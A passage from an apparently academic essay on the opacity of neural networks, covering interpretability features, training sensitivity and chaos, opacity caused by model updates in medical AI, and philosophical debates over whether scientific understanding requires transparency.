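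Features also do not always match the words people use to describe them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A researcher can label a group of these features "say 'during'", but the label then describes the group the researcher put together and leaves out the differences between its members.

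The Jacobian lens produces words directly, so it doesn't need hand-written labels. But these are words the model might output, and an expert still has to decide whether they correspond to a concept in the field.

For some features, researchers know the effect but not the purpose. In the last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One suppresses "Austin" when it is the likely next word. The researchers suspect these features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why there are so many or why they are prominent only in the late layers.

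## Learning dynamics and later updates as sources of opacity, 2025 and 2026

Tracing how a model produces one answer does not explain how its weights got their values. That is a separate puzzle, even for the people who chose the training procedure and can record every step of it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity. The term is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the final parameters resulted from the data. It also covers how fast training converges, what sort of solution it reaches and why surprises such as grokking occur.

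Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a set of possible states and a rule for how one state leads to the next. Scientists describe many natural systems this way, including the weather.

| Part of the system | Weather | Training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature, pressure and wind everywhere | The values of all the weights |
| Starting state | Today's weather | The initial weights |
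| Rule | The equations for moving air | The weight update |
| Environment | Sunlight, for example | The training data |

They then argue that training has three properties that make complex natural systems hard to understand: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

### Small differences at the start

Their example of sensitivity is the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

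$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in generation $n$, as a share of the largest possible population, and $r$ is the growth rate. With $r = 4$, two populations that start almost equal soon differ greatly.

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
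| 9 | 0.843 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

There is no randomness in this. The second population runs almost exactly one generation ahead of the first, reaching 0.533 in generation 9, while the first reaches 0.530 in generation 10. This pattern can't be seen from the last row alone. Other pairs of starting values don't match so closely, but in this case a person could be badly wrong about generation 10 and still describe the course of events correctly.

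Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in 2010 and by He and colleagues in 2015 as evidence that training is sensitive too. These experiments varied the probability distribution from which developers randomly draw a network's initial weights. In one, a network learned to classify images with one spread of initial weights but failed to converge with another. In a second experiment, test error differed by up to 12% depending on the distribution.

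Stein and Raidl admit that this shows sensitivity only if a new distribution counts as a small change. They think it does when only one number in the distribution differs. But changing that number rescales all the weights together, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers shrinks its signal by 10%, about 4% of the signal remains, and if each layer enlarges it by 10%, the signal grows 17-fold. Rescaling all the weights is quite unlike moving one population from 0.51 to 0.52. People can also foresee the effect, and the experiments that revealed the problem helped to make it manageable. A common way to initialise networks now scales the weights according to the number of inputs each unit receives.

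A better test would change only the weights, by a tiny amount. In the exclusive-or network, the bias of $h_2$ is −1. Suppose it starts at −1.99 instead, and that training can change all the weights and biases. On the input (1,1), $h_2$ is then 0.01, and a single training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the bias to about −1.59. If the bias starts at −2.01, $h_2$ is 0 on all four inputs. Its gradients are then 0, so training never changes it, and the network cannot learn exclusive-or with the one hidden unit it has left.

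Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran this kind of test on networks of realistic design. They trained an image classifier to some point, copied it and slightly altered one copy. Then they trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions.

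To decide whether two solutions are different, they mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured how far the loss rose. The two exclusive-or networks from the comparison of the skulls show why this works. Both are perfect, but averaging their weights gives

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

which returns −0.25 for (0,1) and 0.75 for (1,1). Summed over the four inputs, the loss rises from 0 to about 1.06. In the classifiers, the rise remained after Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other, so they think the copies had learned different functions.

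The sensitive period was short. The same alterations had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large alterations mattered, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights. Unlike in textbook chaos, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, and training brought the networks to similar levels of performance. A tiny change therefore made it unpredictable which good solution a run would find, but there was much less doubt that it would find one.

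Training's sensitivity to small changes in the initial weights also depends on the learning rate. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) changed the initial weights of a small digit classifier by at most 0.00000001. At an unusually large learning rate of 10, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data. At small learning rates, it did not grow exponentially from any of the starting points they tried. Training was fastest at a rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point showed exponential growth, so a developer who wants less sensitive training may have to train more slowly.

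### Exact rules, poor foresight

Weather forecasters can't measure the atmosphere exactly, and small measurement errors can change their forecasts a lot. Even if the equations are right, a slightly better measurement can produce a worse forecast. So when a forecast fails, it is hard to know whether the error came from the equations or the measurements.

Stein and Raidl concede that machine learning researchers do not have this problem. The learning algorithm describes exactly how the weights change, and anyone with the right records can run it again.

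According to Stein and Raidl, researchers lose pragmatic understanding, an idea from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. It is the ability to foresee a system's characteristic behaviour without exact calculation, and to control it. Someone with pragmatic understanding of training could choose the initial weights and know roughly how the run would go. In practice, people often guess the settings and adjust them by trial and error.

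This seems right as a description, but sensitivity alone doesn't explain it. Stein and Raidl mention a ball on the ridge of a roof, which may roll down either side after the slightest push. Anyone can foresee this and choose the side by placing the ball slightly off the ridge. A person can also see why a bias of −2.01 leads to failure in the exclusive-or network, and choose a safer value. Sensitivity limits pragmatic understanding when people can't tell where small changes will have large effects, and in a network with millions of weights they usually can't.

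### Feedback between weights

A change to one weight affects the next change to every other weight, because the gradient depends on all the current weights. Stein and Raidl compare this with predators and prey, where a successful hunt reduces the number of prey and makes the next hunt harder.

The smallest network with this kind of feedback has two weights and the output $y = aw$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, use it with a target of 2. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, the first pair gives 1.21 and the second 1.435. Someone who saw only the outputs before this step could not have known that the second network would learn faster.

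In the natural sciences, feedback often prevents researchers from finding a formula for how each part of a system will behave, so they turn to computer simulations, which are opaque in Humphreys's sense. Stein and Raidl point out that machine learning researchers do not need simulations, because they can run the training itself. But without a formula, they must generalise from experiments. Citing Herrmann and colleagues, Stein and Raidl list four problems with this approach: experiments that favour the result the researchers hoped for, too much attention to performance, vague concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results have failed to replicate.

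The link from feedback to these problems is weak. If the exclusive-or network trains only its two output weights on (1,1), each weight's change still depends on the other weight, but every step halves the error. Feedback therefore doesn't always rule out a simple formula. Stein and Raidl say only that feedback might be a source of the difficulty. Biased experiments are a fault of research practice, and people can correct them without changing how networks learn.

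### Small differences in the data

A network must be sensitive to its training data to learn different things from different data, but people often can't tell which differences will matter. Stein and Raidl give the example of a 2009 experiment in which Bengio and colleagues trained a network on pictures of easy shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles), then switched to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well the network did on new pictures depended on whether it had this easy start and on when the switch came.

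In a more dramatic case, Koh and Liang imperceptibly altered one training image, and the retrained classifier changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl rightly conclude that looking at training data sometimes doesn't help anticipate its effect. But Koh and Liang had designed the alteration to have such an effect, so a calculation could identify an influence that wasn't visible in the image.

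Sensitivity to data might also make explanations less general. Some ants forage all day in mild weather but take a break at noon when it is hot, so a biologist needs more than one explanation of their foraging. Similarly, an explanation of grokking on one dataset might fail on another. Stein and Raidl leave this open because they know of no studies that test whether explanations of training, rather than network performance, carry over to different data.

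### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning rather than from a lack of access or human cognitive limits. Networks could not learn as they do without the three properties, so some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They write that searching for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

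The point about access is convincing, but the one about cognitive limits is harder to accept, because pragmatic understanding concerns what a person can foresee without calculating. Someone with a far better memory and intuition might foresee more. In Humphreys's terms, opacity is relative to an agent, so whether the structure of training makes a process opaque depends on the agent's abilities.

Opacity can also end while its source remains. A ball on a ridge is still sensitive to small pushes after people fully understand how it behaves. Some reductions in sensitivity also leave learning fundamentally unchanged. Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start. Together these measures reduced but did not eliminate the effect of early changes, and the networks still learned the task.

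In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) start from the same facts but are much more hopeful. They write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. This is partly a difference in words, since Stein and Raidl would call the result of that complexity opacity. But most of the disagreement is probably about how much detail a person wants. Simon and colleagues do not expect a theory to predict every weight, but want one that predicts overall quantities such as test performance, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

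Cohen and Damian (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, observe that the exact path of the weights often oscillates and is hard to analyse. They instead derive equations for the smoothed path, which predict the long-term course of training quite accurately for a variety of networks. Stein and Raidl cite this work to show that the exact path is hard to analyse, but it is at least as good an example of how to get around that difficulty.

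Wang and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden units and 720 parameters on three inputs. They sorted the units into three groups according to which inputs activated them, and kept five averages for each group. These 15 numbers, a coarser description than the 720 parameters, predicted the network's outputs during training with an error of about $10^{-13}$.

The prediction is valid only while no unit switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and the run was short enough for this to hold. It also covers only those inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of such networks, describing the output exactly for every possible input requires at least two numbers per unit. For 240 units, that is at least 480 numbers, or two-thirds of the parameter count.

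The claim of irreducibility therefore looks plausible if the aim is to predict exactly which function a training run will arrive at, since the only way to find out may be to run it. It looks premature if the aim is to predict how quickly the loss will fall. Stein and Raidl end by recommending a search for the right level of coarse description, which fits badly with the remark about a pipe dream. They also tie understanding closely to foresight, although people can understand a process afterwards. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could not predict when their network would generalise, but they could explain much of what had happened.

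### When a system changes after release

Training often resumes after a system is in use, because the world no longer matches the data the system learned from. Researchers call this mismatch dataset shift. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format, or a celebrity may announce a rare illness, after which many more people ask doctors to test them for it. A diagnostic system performs worse in such conditions if nobody updates it.

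Developers may update a system occasionally, when someone notices a fault, monitor it constantly and update it when necessary, or continuously feed new data back into it. In each case the new version can differ from the old one in ways nobody intended. Hatherley notes that adding data sometimes lowers accuracy. More pretraining does not guarantee stability either. For two of the language tasks Kwok and colleagues tried, fine-tuning was most sensitive to small changes when it started from the most pretrained checkpoint.

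By Hatherley's definition, a model has update opacity when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general its current version gives output $y$ for input $x$ when a previous version gave $z$. He classes this as a type of inference-opacity. Ordinary inference-opacity is "static and atemporal" because it concerns a single version, whereas update opacity concerns the relation between versions.

The opacity caused by updates matters most to people who knew the old version well. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system gradually learns when to rely on it. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates can disrupt these habits, so the person and the system together do worse until the person adjusts. He expects the adjustment to take longer if the person can't see what has changed.

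One might object that this holds machines to a double standard, since medical guidelines also change and many doctors do not know why. Hatherley agrees that this causes trouble too, and cites the confusion over protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But he says that a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind, while an automated system cannot, and it may affect millions of decisions. A language model can produce an answer when asked, but the answer would need checking, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers did not match the traced computation.

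### Two versions and one patient

Suppose a system decides whether patients have an infection, and its developers test the old and new versions on the same 100 patients.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 84 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 4 |

Each version is right for 90 patients, but they disagree on 12, and each is right for half of those. For a doctor with one of these 12 patients who knows only how accurate the two versions are, choosing between them is no better than tossing a coin, even if the doctor also knows which version is newer.

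Suppose each version multiplies a temperature score and a blood score each by a weight, adds the results, and diagnoses an infection if the total is above 0.6. The patient scores 0.8 for temperature and 0.5 for blood.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Blood | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
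| Diagnosis | Infection | No infection | |

Hatherley argues that methods for explaining a single version can't reduce update opacity, because they don't describe earlier versions. That is too strong in this example, because someone with explanations of both versions can subtract one from the other and see that the new version gives less weight to temperature.

But the subtraction works because both explanations are exact, and the usual methods for explaining a neural network are only approximate. If each total could be off by 0.05, the difference between them could be off by 0.10, which is more than the change of −0.06. Subtracting two fairly good explanations can therefore give a useless account of the difference. A doctor will also often have an explanation of the current version only.

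Even an exact comparison of the weights before and after an update doesn't explain why they changed. Perhaps the developers retrained the system after the hospital switched to forehead thermometers, which turned out to be less reliable. A doctor who knew this would have reason to trust the new version for a patient measured with a forehead thermometer, and might prefer the old one if a nurse had used an oral thermometer. In this case, the doctor's reason to prefer one diagnosis comes from knowing the process that led from the first parameter state to the second, not just how the two states differ.

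### Three remedies and their limits

Hatherley considers three remedies designed for update opacity. The first is a bi-factual explanation, which answers a question about two things that actually happened, such as why the new version cleared this patient when the old version diagnosed a similar one. The last column of the table above gives one. Researchers have done little to develop such methods for neural networks. Hatherley expects these explanations to be as unreliable as other post-hoc explanations, and they also give busy doctors more to read.

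The second is dynamic model reporting, in which developers publish a short "update card" with each new version. The card might list changes in accuracy, known biases and the patients who supplied the training data. In the example, it would report 90% accuracy before and after the update, and a reader could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Hatherley objects that cards describe a model in general rather than its reasoning about a particular case, and that nobody could keep producing them if a system changed every other day. But a card that mentioned the thermometers would have given the doctor the information needed, so a card's value depends greatly on whether it gives the reason for the update.

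The third remedy is to choose updates that change less. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

In the example, $C$ is 84/90, or about 93%. A higher score means fewer unpleasant surprises for people who trusted the old version, but requiring a high score tends to limit how much an update can improve the system. Requiring perfect compatibility would rule out an update that got 94 patients right, and so was more accurate than the old version, if it got five patients wrong that the old version had right.

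The score also requires knowing the right answers, and Hatherley points out that doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis. A compatible update gives people less reason to ask what changed, but it does not reduce opacity, because the change is no easier to explain.

Because of these limits, Hatherley thinks interpretable systems may often be the best choice where the stakes are high, at least for now. A doctor could compare two versions of a short decision tree directly, but would still need some record of the update to learn why the developers had changed it.

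### What access to training would give outsiders

Doctors and patients usually don't have these records, because developers keep them. One argument for third-party audits is that outsiders with full access to the training process would understand a complex model about as well as its makers do. In ordinary software, programmers know what each part of their code is for, and a newcomer may need months to catch up. In machine learning, much of the training code comes from standard libraries, and most of the complexity is in the data and the learned weights. The makers can't read the weights either. Training also usually runs separately from the finished product, so auditors have a well-defined process to examine.

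This argument is about access, however, and complete access does not bring understanding. Giving outsiders the same access as the makers would make the two groups more equal, but partly because neither would fully understand the system.

Access would still be useful. Without understanding any of the weights, an auditor might discover that the training data contained no patients over 80, or that some of the test patients were also in the training data. Developers may resist. According to the argument, trade secrets are a weak excuse when most of the code is standard, but for a large language model, the choice of data may be exactly what a company wants to protect.

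The claim that insiders have no advantage is also too strong when the aim is pragmatic understanding. If people find good settings mainly by trial and error, those who have watched many runs fail have probably learned things that the code and data of the successful run do not contain. To catch up, auditors would also need the records of the failed runs, and probably some time with the people who ran them.

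## Whether understanding needs transparency: the dispute up to 2026

Many people use neural networks to understand something other than the networks themselves. Meteorologists, for example, may accept an opaque network if it helps them understand the weather. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand something else. She argues that when scientists fail to understand a phenomenon with a network, the network's opacity is usually not the cause.

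### Understanding a model and understanding with it

Sullivan starts with a model that is easy to follow. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of residents. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

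The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. It does not show that any real city became segregated this way. That requires evidence about why people move, and researchers did not find any until the 1990s. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Knowing more about the model would not have reduced it, because we learn the same thing about segregation whether the rule runs on a checkerboard or on a computer, in any programming language.

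She then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One, from 2017, distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another, from 2018, guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs per person, it scored 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation, which predicts that gay people have facial features less typical of their sex. But many of the features the network used came from grooming or from how people pose for a dating profile. Sullivan concludes that we learn something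 about moles from the first network but nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the second. Since the networks are equally opaque, the difference must come from the evidence linking each one to its subject.

The comparison shows that two equally opaque models can provide different amounts of understanding when evidence from outside the model supports only one of them. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because both models might provide more understanding if they were more transparent.

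The case of the faces also suggests that the two problems are connected. Once people found out that the network relied on grooming, they could see that the evidence did not support the hormone theory. In general, researchers can test whether a pattern in a network also holds in the world only if they know what the pattern is.

Researchers can sometimes learn what a network relies on from its mistakes, without examining its internals. Sullivan's third example, Deep Patient, predicted 78 medical conditions from hospital records but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that for other conditions the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order a test.

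Sullivan accepts that understanding needs some transparency, since people can learn very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks trained networks are not that opaque, because developers know how they trained and tested them and can use indirect methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's output. So a little transparency may be enough if the outside evidence is good. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner take a similar position on neuroscience. They deny any fundamental trade-off between predicting the brain with networks and understanding it.

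Transparency is certainly not sufficient, since even the exclusive-or network teaches an electrician nothing about the wiring of the staircase lamp.

### Higher stakes

In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks for more transparency. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Many philosophers hold that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence people need before accepting a claim.

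Sullivan argues that when more is at stake, researchers need stronger evidence that the patterns they find in a network hold in the world and that the network really uses them. A classifier for handwritten digits needs little evidence of either kind, but the network that classifies faces needs a lot of both, because people have long used theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. If a more reliable method of interpreting that network exists, researchers should use it even if it needs much more computing power. Saliency maps can look the same for several different classes, so they may be good enough for digits but not for faces.

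This seems right about when to accept a claim, but less clearly right about understanding. A researcher's grasp of a network doesn't get worse when somebody decides to use the network in court. That decision only changes how sure the researcher should be before claiming to understand it.

The extra transparency Sullivan has in mind is mainly what Creel calls functional transparency, which means knowing which algorithm the finished network carries out. Sullivan treats training mostly as a question about data. For example, a study of racial bias in American police stops used records that gave each driver's race as the officer had perceived it, and the researchers thought this could introduce errors. That is a good reason to ask where data came from, but a person could know this without knowing how training turned the data into weights. None of this helps someone who wants to understand or repair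 the network itself, an aim Sullivan sets aside while agreeing that opacity can hinder it.

### Does the network contain an explanation?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022 that our poor understanding of networks does limit what we can explain with them. Beisbart developed a detailed argument of this kind in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025).

Beisbart considers scientists who can train a network and use it successfully but know little about what it does with the data. Suppose the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurs, the scientists need an explanation that is at least roughly correct. They must also accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the air had been drier. Beisbart draws these conditions from several rival theories of understanding so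 that his conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

His main example is a set of networks from 2021 that predicted four weather variables across the globe. They did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, although their developers had used almost no meteorology to build them. Beisbart writes such a prediction as an argument with two premises. With $X$ for the weather variables at the start, $Y$ for those at a later time and $f$ for the function the network computes:

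$$X = x, \qquad Y = f(X), \qquad \text{so} \quad Y = f(x)$$

Any explanation would have to be in the second premise. In a conventional simulation, scientists can say what $f$ consists of because they programmed it to follow the Navier–Stokes equations, laws of fluid motion that also explain many things besides the weather. In the network, $f$ is whatever the weights compute. It may contain something equivalent to those laws, but the scientists can't tell, so they can't reason with the explanation and have no grounds for accepting it. At most they can believe that the network contains an explanation, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address themselves.

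The network outputs a long list of temperatures and pressures, but a thunderstorm is a pattern in only a few of them. An argument that derives the whole list therefore includes much that is irrelevant to why the storm occurred.

In a possible counterexample from 2023, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart replies, "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a better counterexample in one respect, since nobody had designed it to add numbers by adding angles. But people already understood addition, and finding out what the network was doing took a great deal of work.

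Beisbart thinks his conclusion is compatible with much of what Sullivan and others have written, because networks can still help scientists find explanations in a longer investigation. Much of the disagreement is about whether "providing" understanding means supplying a useful clue or supplying the explanation. An opaque network can supply a clue, but for it to supply the explanation, someone has to work out what $f$ amounts to in terms of air and water. This requires a good deal of synchronic transparency, but no knowledge of how training produced $f$.

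### When someone can check the result another way

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) says philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that an idea is right. Opacity does no harm in discovery, he argues, because nobody has to defend the source of an idea.

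One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of a knot were connected with its algebraic ones, but had no idea how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a list of geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%, so there probably was a connection. They then measured how strongly the network's performance depended on each geometric property, and three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a number $\mu$, and a number $\lambda$. From these the mathematicians put together a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

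$$\text{slope} = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda / \mu)$$

They conjectured a relation between this slope and the signature. Such a conjecture needs a proof, and the proof does not depend on the network. If the network had misled them, they would have lost some time but would not have proved a false theorem.

Duede's argument is convincing for cases like this, but the network was not quite as opaque as he suggests. The ranking of the geometric properties made it slightly transparent, and the mathematicians used that ranking to see where to look.

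The argument also covers only results that someone can check independently. Duede agrees that opacity matters when the output is itself the finding, and gives the prediction of protein structures as an example. A laboratory could check one prediction by determining that protein's structure, but scientists use the network largely to avoid doing this for every protein. A doctor who must choose a treatment today may have no independent way to check a network's diagnosis. Duede wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established how to justify such outputs without looking inside the network or relying on its past accuracy.

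### Trust based on reliability

Juan Durán has been developing a view he calls computational reliabilism since his work on computer simulations, and *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends it to neural networks. The view adapts Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán's definition is that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

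People usually can't observe directly how often a system is right about new cases, so they have to rely on signs of reliability. Durán distinguishes three types:

- the technical performance of the algorithm;
- scientific practice in the fields that use computers;
- the social construction of reliability.

Together these cover formal methods, measures of accuracy, the skills of experts and the culture of a research field. They apply throughout a system's life, from specification to maintenance. A user does not need to know how the network gets from input to output.

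Durán uses a notorious example to show why good performance alone is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on the same scale used for the sexual orientation network. They retrained it with random labels to test whether it had just memorised the photographs, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

This test suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. It doesn't show that the difference was related to crime, because the network could have used any consistent difference between the sets. Durán says that his account identifies the system as unreliable despite its high score, whereas transparency might seem to justify its verdicts by showing which facial measurements led to them. This slightly understates the value of transparency, because someone who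 learns that a system judges criminality by the curve of a person's mouth has an excellent reason to distrust it.

The phrase "most of the time" also causes problems. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test is right for 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 95 | 495 |
| Test negative | 5 | 9,405 |

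The test is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 people, but only 95 of its 590 positive results (about 16%) are correct. Taken literally, Durán's definition implies that a person is justified in believing a positive result that is probably false. He could answer that we should assess the reliability of positive results separately. Reliabilists then need a principle for how finely to divide the cases, which is a well-known difficulty for reliabilism in general.

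Updates raise a similar problem. In the earlier example of a diagnostic system, the old and new versions were each right for 90 of 100 patients but disagreed about 12. Both versions count as reliable, so the definition seems to justify two opposite diagnoses for each of these 12 patients. Durán's account can include the reason for the update as a fact about maintenance, but a doctor who uses that reason to choose between the diagnoses is no longer relying on general reliability.

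Even where computational reliabilism works, it answers a different question from Beisbart's. Durán asks when researchers are justified in believing an output. Someone may be justified in believing a reliable forecast of rain without knowing why it will rain or how the network arrived at the forecast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction when it calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. It also describes the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem, though someone who only needs a reliable forecast can ignore that problem.

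Like Durán, Sullivan emphasises evidence from outside the model. Durán nevertheless agrees with Räz and Beisbart that she still looks for justification inside the model in at least some of her work. She later demanded evidence of how a network makes its inferences, which fits that reading.

### Tracking and tracing

Many people take part in a scientific project, and it may be enough if some of them can keep it under control. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, where "human in the loop" can mean somebody who presses a button without understanding or influencing anything. He proposes two conditions for what he calls epistemic control:

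- Tracking: what a method or instrument does is responsive to the standards that scientists in the field accept.
- Tracing: at least one scientist can follow how it works or unfolds, in terms that the field accepts.

His example of something that meets both is the polymerase chain reaction, the standard technique for copying DNA. Biologists have benchmarks for each step and can explain how the steps led to the result.

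Networks can fail either condition, tracking or tracing. Tracking fails if a network classifies scans as cancerous because of non-medical information that ended up in the images. The network may score well for the wrong reason, and scientists can't establish that its outputs meet medical standards. Tracing fails when scientists can't follow how the network processes an image. This makes it hard for them to anticipate some failures, such as the drop in performance that unnoticeable changes to a few pixels can cause.

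Humphreys thought problems like these might push people out of the centre of science, because networks build their own representations and nobody can translate these into human terms. Ratti considers this too pessimistic, because control comes in degrees and Humphreys concentrates on the network's internal representations, neglecting other parts of a machine learning project that scientists still control. In psychiatry, for instance, researchers can choose to give a network meaningful quantities, such as the thickness of the cortex, instead of raw brain scans. They can then explain the inputs in psychiatric terms, even if they can't follow what the network does with them.

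Ratti's wording is a little unclear about whether tracking requires a system to meet the standards or only requires that people can establish whether it does. The exclusive-or network with $v_2 = -1.5$ gives the wrong output for (1,1), and anyone can establish this and trace the cause. If tracking requires correct behaviour, people lack full control over this network even though they understand it completely. The second reading is more plausible, and Ratti's statement that control does not guarantee success also suggests it.

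Of the accounts so far, Ratti's comes closest to asking for process transparency, because tracing means following how something unfolds. But the thing traced can be anything from a single instrument to an entire research project. Scientists may be able to trace the project, including who chose the data and why, while the computation inside the network remains opaque. That may be enough for a laboratory deciding whether to publish, but it wouldn't explain why the network classified a particular scan as cancerous.

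### "We designed and built them"

These philosophers all accept that networks are opaque but disagree about how much this matters. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the premise that networks are opaque. They compare talk of networks as black boxes with mysterianism, the view that humans can't understand the mind. They consider this view inappropriate at best and malicious at worst when people apply it to machines, whether or not it is right about minds.

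Guest and colleagues argue that we understand neural networks because we designed and built their structure, know what they are for, and know which mathematical function we want them to approximate. In their view, what remains is mostly unpredictability, and experts understand pendulums and databases even though these also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. Guest and colleagues think that "understanding" has no technical meaning when people deny that we understand networks, and that the word serves to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

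In a reply to the preprint, the blogger kripken (2026) quotes further steps of its argument. Guest and colleagues argue that a single unit does essentially the same calculation as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that everyone agrees we understand. They ask why, if we understand one unit, we would stop understanding when there are thousands. They do admit one gap in our knowledge, the data that a model stores in compressed form.

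Much of this is right. Nobody has to suppose that a network contains a hidden ingredient, and unpredictability is not the same as a lack of understanding. Anyone can learn the rule of the logistic map in a minute and still find its tenth generation hard to predict. The claim that no one can understand networks is false as stated, because Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how a trained network adds. A company that calls its product incomprehensible may also find it easier to avoid responsibility for what the product does. But a commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, and researchers with nothing to sell make it too.

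The weakest step in the argument is the one from a single unit to many. A single unit can't compute exclusive-or, but three can do it together, and someone who studied each unit separately would not learn that $h_2$ cancels part of $h_1$. kripken extends the point to networks in general: with enough units and the ability to run in a loop, a network can in principle carry out any algorithm, which no single unit can do. As kripken admits, this shows only what networks could do, and which algorithms training finds is an open question. But it means that knowing the units leaves open a great many possibilities for what the network computes.

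### What the builders know about the result

We can use the two exclusive-or networks from the comparison of the skulls to test whether the three kinds of knowledge add up to knowledge of what a particular network computes. Both networks have two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. People built both for the same purpose, and both give the correct answer for all four input combinations, so everything on Guest and colleagues' list is the same for both. But one network adds up its inputs and then corrects the total, while the other has a separate unit for each of the two cases in which the answer is 1.

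The difference matters for other inputs. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. Someone who knew only the design and the purpose could not say which output to expect.

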